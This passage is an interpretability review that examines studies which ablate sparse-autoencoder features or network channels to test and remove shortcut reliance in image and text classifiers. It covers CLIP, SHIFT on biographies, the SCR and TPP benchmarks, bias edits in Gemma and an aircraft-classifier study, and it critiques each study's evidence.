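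Joseph and colleagues also tested a shortcut that is easy to add to any image. If someone writes "tiger" across a photograph of a dog, CLIP may label it "tiger". They added words to photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and compared feature values on the versions with and without text. Both versions contain the same picture, so the difference in a feature's average reflects the text and not other things that usually appear with text. They ablated 495 features, including some they added because their decoder directions resembled those of the features already selected. Accuracy on three sets of images with misleading text rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by only 0.7 points.

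### Removing directions without labels

All the methods so far need someone to mark which images contain the shortcut. Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, leave that to CLIP. Their method, DIAL, needs only the name of the shortcut, such as "male" and "female". CLIP sorts the images by comparing them with a description of each attribute, and every SAE feature gets a score:

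```
score = (mean value with attribute − mean value without it) × cosine(decoder direction, text vector of attribute)
```

The cosine factor was almost unnecessary. On Waterbirds with a large CLIP model (ViT-L/14), worst-group accuracy was 68.9% with the mean difference alone, 68.7% with the full score and 50.3% with the cosine alone.

DIAL selects the features with the largest scores and finds the subspace that their decoder directions span. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that subspace, the edited vector is

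```
ê_clean = ê − λ Q Qᵀ ê
```

where ê is the SAE's reconstruction of CLIP's output vector and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. DIAL applies this edit only to suspicious images, meaning those that lie closer to the centre of another class or whose nearest neighbours mostly have another predicted label.

| Dataset | Worst group, original | Worst group, DIAL | Average, original | Average, DIAL |
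|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour, with gender as shortcut) | 73.4 | 85.2 | 81.2 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds | 31.9 | 68.7 | 83.7 | 82.6 |
| ISIC | 42.2 | 68.4 | 70.2 | 70.7 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 44.8 | 48.3 | 61.8 | 61.1 |
| Satellite images (62 classes) | 18.1 | 19.9 | 26.0 | 26.1 |

The improvements are large on CelebA, Waterbirds and ISIC. The X-ray percentages are consistent with a worst group of 29 patients. If the group is that size, the gain is one patient.

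DIAL corrects classifiers impressively well for a method that needs no labels, but it is harder to interpret as a test of whether particular features carry the shortcut. Yalavarthi and colleagues found projection much more effective than setting the selected features to zero, and they suggest that it also removes shortcut features they had failed to identify. That helps with correction, but it means the effect can't be attributed to the selected features alone. In the small digit classifier, erasing everything along the colour direction likewise removed part of the shape feature's contribution.

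Much of the Waterbirds gain also comes from choosing which images to edit. With ViT-L/14, editing every image raised worst-group accuracy to 51.6%, and editing only the suspicious ones raised it to 69.2%. The choice of SAE mattered just as much, with three designs giving 41.5%, 56.0% and 68.7%. On the X-rays, two of the three designs lowered worst-group accuracy below that of the original CLIP.

Ablation can badly damage information it is meant to preserve. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) tried to remove gender from CLIP's output vectors for CelebA while keeping hair colour. They subtracted the contributions of the 16 features whose values differed most between men and women, and kept the reconstruction error. The worst group's ROC-AUC for hair-colour classification fell from 0.75 to 0.53. ROC-AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a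 random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

They think the features represent "human + male" and "human + female" instead of gender alone, so ablating them also removes human traits such as hair. Another possible explanation is that the selection method included a feature for blond hair among the 16, since such a feature differs strongly between the sexes in CelebA, where blond hair is much more common among women. A sample with equal numbers of blond men and blond women would help distinguish these explanations.

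To fix this, they trained a small classifier to tell men from women using the 16 features, used that classifier to combine the features' encoder weights into one direction, and removed only that direction. This kept the ROC-AUC at 0.75 but removed less of the gender bias than ablation had. They measured bias by how far the mix of men and women in CLIP's search results differed from the mix in the dataset.

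### Switching off channels instead of features

This kind of test does not require an SAE. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextCAM*, trained a linear layer on top of a frozen ResNet-50 to recognise cubes, balls and cylinders in computer-drawn scenes. In the training images, 90% of the cubes were blue, 90% of the balls were red and 90% of the cylinders were yellow. They trained a linear probe to predict colour from the same 2,048 ResNet channels, took the 64 channels with the largest weights for each colour, and set these channels, 175 in total, to zero.

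Accuracy rose from 87.7% to 95.3% on a validation split where, as in the training data, colour matches the right answer for 90% of images. This gain is surprising because removing colour should help little on such a split. On a test split with balanced colours, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 84.3%.

The two splits together give a rough estimate of what happened to each kind of input. Let A be the accuracy on aligned inputs and C the accuracy on conflicting ones. Conflicting inputs make up a tenth of the validation split and two thirds of the test split, so before the edit

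```
0.9 A + 0.1 C = 87.7
A/3 + 2C/3   = 75.7
```

This gives A ≈ 90% and C ≈ 69%. The same equations for the edited classifier give 97% and 78%.

| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned inputs (estimated) | 90 | 97 | 7 |
| Conflicting inputs (estimated) | 69 | 78 | 9 |

With 300 images in each split, these estimates could be off by several points, and they assume that aligned inputs are equally hard in both splits. Still, the edit seems to have helped almost as much when colour indicated the right class as when it indicated the wrong one. The gap between the two kinds of input, which indicates a colour shortcut, fell from about 21 points to 19. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the edit reduced reliance on the shortcut, but most of the gain looks like a general improvement. For instance, the linear layer may have fitted noise in the channels that the edit set to zero. They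 don't report a run with 175 random channels set to zero, which would have tested this directly.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) provides another reason for caution. Whitening activations before training a linear classifier significantly improved worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Whitening rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction, without singling out any shortcut, so an edit can help the worst group even if nobody has located the shortcut.

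De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment in *Bias In, Bias Out?*. They trained a digit classifier on images whose background colour matched the label 99% of the time, froze its weights and learned which units to switch off. Accuracy on unbiased test images rose from 88.9% to 96.1%. Switching off random units, or those with the smallest weights, never improved on the original classifier. Switching off well-chosen units can therefore reduce a classifier's reliance on a shortcut.

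They learned which units to remove by training for accuracy on the training images, with more weight on the conflicting ones, and penalising the colour information that remained before the final layer. The extra weight alone gave 96.0%, while the penalty alone gave 91.1%, slightly below the 91.9% they got with neither. So in this classifier, the effect on conflicting inputs was a much better guide to which units to remove than the amount of colour information. Ranking features by correlation relies on information about the shortcut and does not measure that effect.

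### From a set of features to one feature

Ahsan and colleagues ablated 1% of an SAE's features at once, and Joseph and colleagues ablated 495 features to protect CLIP from written words. Such results can show that a set of features carries the shortcut, but not that any single feature in the set does. The same limit applies to the hand-picked sets that researchers have ablated in text classifiers.

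Suppose a malignant lesion next to a bandage gets 5 points towards "malignant" from its shape and 8 points towards "benign" from a set of 20 features. The score is −3, so the classifier wrongly labels the lesion "benign". In one version of this classifier, a single feature supplies all 8 points and the other 19 only correlate with bandages. In another, each of the 20 features supplies 0.4 points.

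| Edit | Score if one feature supplies 8 points | Score if each of 20 supplies 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | −3 |
| Ablate all 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Ablate the most influential feature | 5 | −2.6 |
| Ablate all except the most influential | −3 | 4.6 |

Ablating the whole set gives the same result in both versions. The last two rows distinguish the versions by testing whether one feature is enough to correct the error and whether it is enough to cause it. Ahsan and colleagues could learn much of this by plotting the steep part of their curve one feature at a time. A jump at a single feature would support calling it a bandage feature, at least if the effect held on new images. A gradual rise over dozens of features would mean that the SAE had spread the bandage across them.

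Joseph and colleagues edited single features, but they amplified them and did not use the shortcut datasets. They set one feature at a time to a fixed value in every patch of an image and measured how CLIP's probabilities shifted over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. At a value of 150, which they chose because larger values changed nothing further, 1,322 of the 12,000 features they sampled from layer 11 had a clear effect. About 100 of these moved all of the probability to a single word, such as "dragon", so some individual features give precise control over CLIP's output. They would have to ablate one such feature alone on waterbirds photographed against land to find out whether it also makes CLIP mistake a waterbird for a landbird.

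## Text classifiers trained on confounded labels

The tests on image classifiers all started with a known shortcut, and most needed images labelled for it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called SHIFT for a harder case, in which the training data contain no inputs where the shortcut and the intended property conflict. The labels therefore fit both equally well, and a person has to tell them apart by looking at features.

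Marks and colleagues took their data from Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies labelled for profession and gender. They trained on only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier that sorted men from women would fit the labels perfectly. They tested on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The classifier was a small language model, Pythia-70M, with a linear layer on top, and they trained only the linear layer. Pythia splits a biography into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes activations for each token at every layer. The linear layer takes as input the activations from Pythia's second-to-last layer, averaged over all the tokens in the biography.

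### Ranking, judging and ablating

SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's loss on the training data, and keep the features whose effect exceeds a threshold.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear layer on the same biased data.

For the first step, let m(x) = −log C(y|x), where C(y|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If a feature has the value a, the effect of removing it is

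```
IE = m(x with a set to 0) − m(x)
```

A positive effect means that the classifier does worse without the feature. Calculating the effects exactly would require a separate run for every feature. Marks and colleagues had too many features for this to be practical, because they had trained SAEs on the token embeddings and at three places in each layer, with 64 times as many features as each activation has entries. They therefore estimated the effects from gradients, which a single backward pass gives for many features at once. The simplest estimate is the gradient prediction described earlier, which here is −a · ∂m/∂a.

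This estimate can miss a large effect. Suppose a later unit copies a feature's value up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything higher. If the feature is at 3, ablating it lowers the unit from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is zero and so is the estimate. Marks and colleagues instead used the gradients at ten points between zero and the natural value:

```
IE ≈ −a · average of ∂m/∂a at αa,  for α = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9
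```

In the example, four of the ten points (0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9) lie below 1, so the estimated change in the unit is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, close to the true −1. The simple estimate was usually good in Pythia but too low in the earliest layers, where the averaged estimate was much better.

They summed each feature's effect over the tokens of a biography, then averaged over biographies. Sixty-seven features passed the threshold. This ranking cannot separate gender features from profession features, because both help the classifier on the training data.

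In the second step, Marks and colleagues judged each feature by looking at the passages from a general text collection that activated it most, and at the words whose predicted probability changed most when they ablated it. One feature was active on female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it as irrelevant. They kept another that was active on "RN" and "nurse". They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant, without using any labels beyond those in the training set.

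A person can only do this if the features make sense. Marks and colleagues asked volunteers, mostly machine-learning researchers, to rate the interpretability of features and neurons from 0 to 100. The features with the largest effects on the biography classifier averaged 81.5, and the corresponding neurons averaged 36.0. The raters tended to label features by topic, such as politics, and to overlook grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns.

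### Results on the biographies

Marks and colleagues measured the percentage of the classifier's answers that matched the profession (P) and the percentage that matched the gender (G). A correct answer matches both labels on aligned biographies (male professors and female nurses) but only the profession on conflicting ones. Because the four groups are equal in size, accuracy is P + G − 50 on aligned biographies and P − G + 50 on conflicting ones. The last two columns of the table come from these formulas.

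| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Aligned | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 98.7 | 52.3 |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 92.8 | 84.2 |
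| Similarity to 20 job-related words | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 93.4 | 73.2 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

Ablating the 55 features raised accuracy by 60 points on conflicting biographies and lowered it by 7 points on aligned ones. Removing a shortcut should have this effect, and the contrast is sharper than in most of the image experiments. General damage to the classifier is unlikely to produce such a contrast. Imperfect reconstruction is also an unlikely cause, because Marks and colleagues treat the reconstruction error as a separate part of the activation and keep it.

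After retraining, the match with gender fell slightly further, to 52.0%. Retraining could easily have undone the correction, since gender still predicted profession perfectly in the training biographies. Gender was apparently no longer an easy cue in the edited activations, so the new linear layer had to learn profession.

Marks and colleagues call the two rows "chosen with gender labels" skylines, meaning comparison methods that use information SHIFT doesn't have. For each, they used the balanced biographies to find the 55 units that contributed most to predicting gender. Ablating the features found this way gave the same profession accuracy as ablating the ones a person had picked, so the human judgements were about as good as labels. Ablating neurons worked much worse, even with the labels. Comparing equal numbers of features and neurons is fair in terms of how much a person would have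 to inspect, but not in terms of how much of the network each edit changes.

The feature skyline's worst-group accuracy of 62.9% is doubtful. The other two numbers in that row imply an average of 84.2% over the two conflicting groups, so if one group had scored 62.9%, the other would have needed 105.5%. SHIFT's apparent 13-point lead in the worst group is therefore weak evidence that selecting features by human judgment works better than selecting them using labels.

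### Ten word features and a list of pronouns

Critics later reran the experiment and argued that the task is too easy to show what SHIFT can do. They ablated only the 10 features in the SAE on the token embeddings. A token's embedding is the vector a language model assigns to it before using any context, so a feature there can respond to the word "she" but not to what a sentence implies. Ablating these 10 features gave 85.6% profession accuracy and 72.3% in the worst group, about nine tenths of the gain in profession accuracy from ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave about 84% and 58.5%.

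The two gains add up to far more than the total because the sets remove some of the same information. A later-layer feature that detects a woman's biography may get much of its information from the pronouns, so ablating either the pronouns or the detector would interrupt the same path.

The critics also tried a method without SAEs, deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and training a linear layer on what was left. With activations from an early layer of Pythia, profession accuracy was 93.7% and worst-group accuracy was 89.2%, as good as SHIFT with retraining. At the layer that Marks and colleagues used, however, word deletion gave only 86.5%, against SHIFT's 93.1%, and somebody without balanced test data would not have known which layer to prefer. Still, word deletion is much easier to set up than SHIFT, which needs a whole set of SAEs.

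One reply to the critics accepted that simple deletion matches SHIFT on this task when both have the same information. More damagingly, it conceded that SHIFT may have worked only because ablating these features amounts to deleting gendered words, in which case it could fail wherever deletion fails. The success of the later-layer features is very weak evidence against this, since many of them also just detect gendered pronouns and names. To settle the question, the reply proposed comparing the two methods on a task such as product reviews, where the shortcut is the reviewer's sentiment, because a list of positive words would be much harder to complete than a list of pronouns.

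The reply did defend one advantage of SHIFT, which is that a person going through its 67 features could discover the gender shortcut, whereas someone deleting words must already suspect it to choose the right ones. The biographies don't test this, because everyone involved knew about gender from the start. A better test would give the features to people who haven't been told about the shortcut and count how many find it.

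The objection concerns SHIFT's usefulness more than the causal finding. Ablating 10 word-level features in the finished classifier moved most of its errors, which is good evidence that the classifier depended on gendered words. It even makes the explanation more specific. (The deletion experiment is weaker evidence on this point, because it trained a new classifier and did not examine the old one.)

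### Spurious Correlation Removal

SHIFT requires human work for each SAE, so it is impractical for comparing hundreds of them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) automated it in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* as a score called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). They train a linear classifier on perfectly confounded data, ablate a fixed number of SAE features and measure its accuracy on balanced data.

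Their classifier acts directly on the SAE's output, so they can rank features without the averaged gradients:

```
attribution = (d · w) × (mean value with the concept − mean value without it)
```

Here d is the feature's decoder direction and w is a linear probe's weight vector. Suppose d · w is 2 for a feature that responds to "she", and the feature's average activation is 1.5 in women's biographies and 0.1 in men's. Its attribution is 2 × (1.5 − 0.1) = 2.8. A comma feature with the same d · w but equal averages has an attribution of 0. The first factor measures how strongly the feature affects the probe's output and the second measures how well it tracks the concept, so attribution is high only when both are large.

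In one version, Karvonen and colleagues rank features by attribution to the biased classifier and replace the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model's agreement with the researchers' own labels was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a quicker version, which became the standard one, they rank features by attribution to a second probe, trained to predict the shortcut, and use no judge. Because this version needs labels for the shortcut, it doesn't test whether SHIFT can reveal a shortcut that nobody had named.

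The score expresses the improvement as a fraction of what was possible:

```
SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_balanced − A_biased)
```

A_biased and A_ablated are the biased classifier's accuracies before and after the edit, and A_balanced is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended property. A score of 0 means no improvement, and a score of 1 means ablation closed the whole gap. For SHIFT on the biographies, the score would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

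When labels are perfectly confounded, the network and the training procedure determine which property the classifier learns, and therefore which one counts as the shortcut in SCR. Classifiers relied mostly on gender in Pythia-70M but mostly on profession in the larger Gemma-2-2B, so Karvonen and colleagues reversed the test for Gemma, ablating profession to improve the prediction of gender. For professors and nurses, the best SAE raised gender accuracy from 64% to 83% and lowered profession accuracy from 86% to 65%. With large batches, the Gemma classifier barely learned gender, with an accuracy below 55%, so they reduced the batch size until it learned a mixture of the two.

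Karvonen and colleagues reached 90% profession accuracy with one newer TopK SAE at layer 4 of Pythia, slightly more than the 88% they got with the original SAEs at 16 places and the embedding. Activations at layer 4 already include context, so this is mild evidence that SHIFT doesn't work only by deleting words, although those activations can still carry the pronouns.

A companion score, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), does without a shortcut. The researcher trains one probe for each of several classes, such as accountant, dentist and architect, then ablates the features most important to one class and records the loss of accuracy in every probe:

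```
TPP = average loss in the targeted probes − average loss in the other probes
```

If ablating the dentist features lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 5 on average, the difference is 0.25. TPP works on any text collection with several classes, so it is easy to extend. It tests whether an SAE separates related concepts, not whether a classifier relies on the wrong concept.

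### Recent scores

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes both scores in a standard suite and applies it to more than 200 SAEs. It averages SCR over eight pairs of classes, four from the biographies and four from Amazon reviews, where product category replaces profession and sentiment replaces gender. The edits ablate between 5 and 500 features and add the reconstruction error back.

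For most SAE designs, scores fell as the SAE grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, even though reconstruction improved and individual features became easier to interpret. Ablating more features in the larger SAEs did not remove the pattern. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a larger SAE divides a concept into narrower features, so a fixed number of them covers less of it. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, were the exception, and their scores generally improved with size. Ablating a single feature to test for a shortcut may therefore give a weaker result in an SAE with better reconstruction and more interpretable features.

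Chanin gives recent values for a widely used SAE with 65,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each value is an average over five runs with different random seeds.

| Score | Features ablated | Mean | Smallest reliable difference between two single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR | 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP | 50 | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.345 | 0.039 |

The SCR values are another reason to distrust null results. These classifiers rely on the unwanted property by design, yet ablating the 10 features that seemed most responsible closed only 17% of the gap, and ablating 500 closed 35%. These numbers can't be fairly compared with the 0.86 from SHIFT, which comes from one easy pair of professions, a much smaller model and many SAEs at once.

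Both scores look like unreliable measures of SAE quality. Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens and computed the scores during training. With 500 features ablated, SCR and TPP declined as training went on. With 10 features, SCR still declined for two of the four SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier reported rising scores, but their 2024 SAEs trained for only 200 million tokens and gained most of their SCR in the first tenth of that, so the scores could rise early in training and decline later. Chanin also compared four similar SAE variants using three training seeds, and with 5 or 10 features, a different variant had the best SCR for each seed. Because of these results and the synthetic tests, in which a perfect SAE scored lower than flawed ones, Chanin recommended against using either score to evaluate SAEs.

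Researchers still use SCR and TPP. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses SCR as one measure to compare two ways of training SAEs. The new method does better throughout on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma-2-2B it does better only when more than about 110 features are active at once. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) use SCR and TPP more cautiously in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, which studies language models trained repeatedly on their own output. They rely mainly on probes on a few features and treat SCR and TPP as supporting evidence.

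### Attribution and correlation in Gemma-2-9B

Many of the image experiments selected features by their correlation with the shortcut, while SHIFT selects them by their estimated effect. Shan and Mueller (2025) compared the two rules in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. They also examined whether ablation can reduce a stereotype without destroying the model's ability to recognise the stereotyped group. That side effect ruined hair-colour classification when Bărbălau and colleagues ablated gender features in CLIP.

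Their model, Gemma-2-9B, is a general language model that they prompted to act as a classifier. One prompt lists eight first names and asks for a race or gender label after each. Another lists eight of 41 professions and asks for the same labels. Names carry real information about gender and race, so accuracy on names should survive the edit. A profession determines neither, so Shan and Mueller treat any departure from an even spread of labels as bias. They measure it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

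```
KL = Σ P(c) log( P(c) / R(c) )
```

where P(c) is the share of answers giving label c and R(c) is the share in an even spread. KL is zero when the two agree and grows as the answers concentrate on one label.

In each layer they ablated 100 features, either those with the largest attribution to the model's answer, computed with the same averaged gradients that Marks and colleagues used, or those with the strongest correlation with the label. They drew the features from either the name task or the profession task.

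| Features drawn from | Rule | Accuracy on names (%) | Bias on professions (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race: no edit | – | 94.9 | 0.910 |
| Race, names | Attribution | 92.9 | 0.599 |
| Race, names | Correlation | 95.2 | 1.125 |
| Race, professions | Attribution | 94.3 | 0.700 |
| Race, professions | Correlation | 81.1 | 1.011 |
| Gender: no edit | – | 87.3 | 0.686 |
| Gender, names | Attribution | 88.0 | 0.644 |
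| Gender, names | Correlation | 87.5 | 0.656 |
| Gender, professions | Attribution | 87.3 | 0.662 |
| Gender, professions | Correlation | 87.6 | 0.690 |

For race, selecting features by attribution worked as Shan and Mueller had hoped. Editing features drawn from the name task cut bias by 34% and lowered accuracy on names by 2 points. Selecting features by correlation increased bias in both cases, and in one of them it also lowered accuracy by 14 points. This is consistent with the earlier findings of Guo and colleagues on ranking by correlation.

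For gender, recognition was preserved, but bias changed little. The best edit lowered KL by 6%, and nearly all professions kept the same score. Shan and Mueller single out cook, CEO and supervisor, whose scores fell by 0.59, 0.54 and 0.54. Averaged over 41 professions, these three drops equal 0.041, nearly the same as the average improvement of 0.042.

The ranking reversed when the model assigned a level of education to each profession, with the actual distribution in US labour statistics as the reference. Ablating by correlation lowered KL by 31%, while ablating by attribution raised it by 75%. After the attribution edit, the model answered "Bachelor" for nearly every profession. Its answers for teachers went from 75% Bachelor and 25% Master to 100% Bachelor. Shan and Mueller use the term "prior collapse" for this effect, in which the model falls back on its most common answer without the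 ablated features. A plausible reason is that education really does depend on profession, so the features with the largest effect on the answer include those that carry legitimate information. In SHIFT's second step, which this experiment leaves out, a person would keep such features.

The race result is also less secure than it appears in the table. When Shan and Mueller asked for the label before the name or profession instead of after it, every race ablation reduced accuracy and increased bias. This order should matter less if the features encode a general racial stereotype. The features with the highest attribution also cast doubt on that interpretation, since they respond to numbers, dates, technical prose and programming syntax. Shan and Mueller think the model associates formal language with competence, and competence with race. A more mundane explanation is that the prompts require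 a rigid list with dashes, and the features help to produce that format. Attribution edits did raise perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the output is to another language model, by 30% on average, against 4% for correlation edits. However, the best race edit raised it by only 3.4%, so damaged formatting probably doesn't fully explain the result.

Their most convincing evidence comes from Winogender, a set of 720 ordinary sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of these, the conflicting inputs, the pronoun goes against the stereotype for the occupation. Ablating the attribution features for gender and profession raised accuracy on the conflicting inputs from 69.6% to 79.6%, or about 24 more sentences. The overall accuracy implies that accuracy on the other 480 fell from 83.0% to 82.3%, so the edit helped only where the stereotype misled the model.

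On those sentences, though, the selection rule made little difference. Selecting by correlation reached 78.6%, and two rules that combined the rankings reached 78.3% and 78.9%, so the best and worst rules differ by about three sentences. Shan and Mueller's comparison also lacks a control with 100 random features per layer.

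## Feature edits compared with edits to the image

Deleting "she" from a biography changes the input, while ablating a feature for "she" changes one part of the network's representation of that input. With images, researchers can likewise repaint a red digit green, or leave the image unchanged and switch off the "red" feature.

Recolouring an image directly tests whether a classifier uses colour, because it shows whether the classifier's answer changes when the colour does. It needs no SAE, choice of layer or feature label, so it is the natural check on a feature edit. If ablating the "red" feature flips the label of red 7s but painting them green does not, the feature probably represents something else. For the blue-feathers edit, the matching check would be to repaint the jay's feathers grey. Recolouring can't replace the feature edit, though, because it doesn't show which part of the network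 represents the colour.

Both edits can work and still change the score by different amounts. In the small digit classifier, colour contributes 6 points to the score of a red 7 and shape contributes −4. Suppose painting the digit green also switches on a "green" feature, which contributes −3.

| Run | Score |
|---|---|
| Red 7 | 2 |
| Red 7 with the red feature ablated | −4 |
| Green 7 | −7 |
| Green 7 with the red feature set back to 3 | −1 |

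Recolouring lowers the score by 9 points, and ablation lowers it by 6. The last run recolours the image but keeps the feature at its old value. This recovers 6 of the 9 points, so two thirds of the effect of colour goes through this feature. This run most directly tests whether the concept affects the output through the feature.

### What can go wrong with an image edit

Recolouring a digit takes simple arithmetic on its pixels. Photographs are harder to edit, and researchers often use generative models for them, trained on photographs with the same correlations as the classifier's training data. An edit can therefore change the property that the test is supposed to hold fixed.

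The clearest examples are edits to faces. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes fast editing methods that change hair colour and gender together when applied to a blond-hair classifier. If the classifier's answer changes after such an edit, either property could be the cause. Another method, ACE, put dark patches on some women's chins when it made them look older. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) attributes this error to the correlation between beards and age among men.

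More careful instructions to the editing model may not help. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) argues that a text prompt doesn't specify which properties depend on which, so the model relies on correlations in its training data, and even minor edits can have spurious side effects. Researchers may also want some side effects. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) distinguishes edits that change only the target property from edits that also change related ones, as when ageing a face turns the hair grey. A shortcut test usually needs the first kind, because it measures how the classifier responds to one property while the others stay the same.

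A mask can limit where the image changes. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) tests glasses as a suspected cue in a network that predicts a number from a face. It masks the area around the eyes, has an image editor fill it in with the prompt "a person wearing glasses", and compares the predictions before and after. The rest of the face stays the same, but the editor may also redraw the eyes behind the glasses.

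Blurring or blanking out a region avoids the generative model's biases but produces images unlike any in the training data, so a classifier may react to the blur itself. The usual control is to blur another region of the same size, which helps only if the two regions are otherwise comparable.

### Blurred aircraft parts and ablated features

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Deepshik Sharma, June 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of the two kinds of edit. Sharma fine-tuned ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional image network, to sort photographs into 70 aircraft families, and the network classified 92.2% of the test images correctly. Its last stage produces a 768-number activation for each patch in a 7×7 grid over the photograph. The network then averages the 49 activations and classifies the average. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the activations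 before they are averaged.

For each feature, Sharma collected the 50 test patches that activated it most. From the 100 features with the highest average activation over those patches, Sharma picked eight by hand that seemed to show recognisable things, including landing gear, cockpits, fuselage windows, the struts between a biplane's wings, and flap track fairings (housings under the wing). The labels are approximate, and one landing-gear feature was also active on engines. For three of the eight, all the top patches came from a single aircraft family.

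Sharma then edited the images and the features separately, using each feature's 50 top patches. The table shows averages over the eight features.

| Edit | Drop in the true class's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the feature's patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur the 3×3 region around the feature's patch | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3×3 region | 1.074 | 4.5% |
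| Ablate the feature in its top patch | 0.007 | 0% |
| Ablate the feature in all 49 patches | 0.098 | 0% |
| Ablate a random feature in all 49 patches | 0.000 | 0% |

For the feature edits, Sharma measured the drop from an unedited reconstruction, so the SAE's own errors don't count towards it.

Sharma's explanation is that the evidence for an aircraft type is spread over many features and places, so the features help to find important regions but no single feature decides the label. The contrast between 22.0% and zero is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because most of it has a simpler cause. A blur removes everything in the region, not just one feature. Blurring around a fairing also removes the edge of the wing, perhaps part of an engine and any paint on the fuselage. Nine patches are 18% of the picture, and blurring that much could easily make a classifier lose a label even if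 every cue had exactly one feature.

The random regions are not quite a fair comparison either. Sharma cropped the photographs to the aircraft, but the rectangular crops still contain a lot of sky and runway. The selected features mostly respond to parts of the aircraft, so their patches lie on it, while some of the random regions don't. Blurring random regions of the aircraft itself would test whether these features mark especially important places.

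Blurring nine times the area lowered the score 9.4 times as much, which is roughly what would happen if each patch contributed its own share to the score. The larger blur's effect is therefore not good evidence for Sharma's suggestion that a single cue extends over its surroundings.

Ablation's small effect also helps explain the zero in the last column. The 3×3 blur reduced the true class's lead over its strongest competitor by 4.9 points on average, and 78% of predictions still didn't change. Ablating a feature everywhere reduced the lead by only 0.113, so it had little chance of changing a label.

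The scores support part of Sharma's explanation. Only the averaging and the classifier come after the edited layer, so no later layer could have made up for the missing feature. A blur can at most remove the feature completely, as ablation did, and ablation lowered the score by an average of 0.098. The feature's contribution can therefore explain only about 2% of the 4.5-point drop. Nearly all the rest must have come from changes in other features, because the SAE captured 99.78% of the variance in the activations.

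The results for individual features show the same pattern. Of the eight features, blurring the image around the fairings feature's patches had the largest effect, lowering the score by 5.8 points and changing 54% of predictions. Ablating that feature everywhere had the smallest effect, lowering the score by 0.012. Across the eight features, the rank correlation between the score drops from blurring and from ablation is about −0.07. This estimate is very uncertain with so few features, but it provides no evidence that a feature found in an important region is itself important.

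What the study can't settle is whether the classifier uses many cues or the SAE has split a few cues into many features. The SAE's training makes the second possibility a serious one. Sharma averaged the squared error over 768 entries and the sparsity penalty over 8,192 features, with a weight of 0.01. In the form of the loss given earlier, that is

```
‖x − x̂‖² + 0.00094 ‖f‖₁        since 0.01 × 768 / 8,192 ≈ 0.00094
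```

If a feature's decoder direction has length 1 and doesn't overlap with others, this penalty removes the feature only when its contribution is below about 0.0005. Blurring a 3×3 region, by comparison, lowered the selected features' values by about 1.6. The penalty therefore did little to make the SAE use only a few features per patch, and Sharma doesn't report how many were active. A single landing-gear cue could be spread over dozens of features, or over near-duplicates.

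The two ablation results also suggest that the features are less local than their labels. Because the network averages the patches, a feature's effect on the score should be roughly proportional to its total value over the grid. Ablating a feature everywhere had 14 times the effect of ablating it only in its top patch, so its total must be about 14 times its peak. A feature for one landing gear should be active in only a few patches. For the feature that Sharma labelled as wing and engine regions of the Boeing 747, the ratio is about 24, which is nearly half the number of patches in the grid. That feature also had the largest ablation effect of the eight, and its top 50 patches all came from 747s, so it may represent "747" more than any part of the aircraft.

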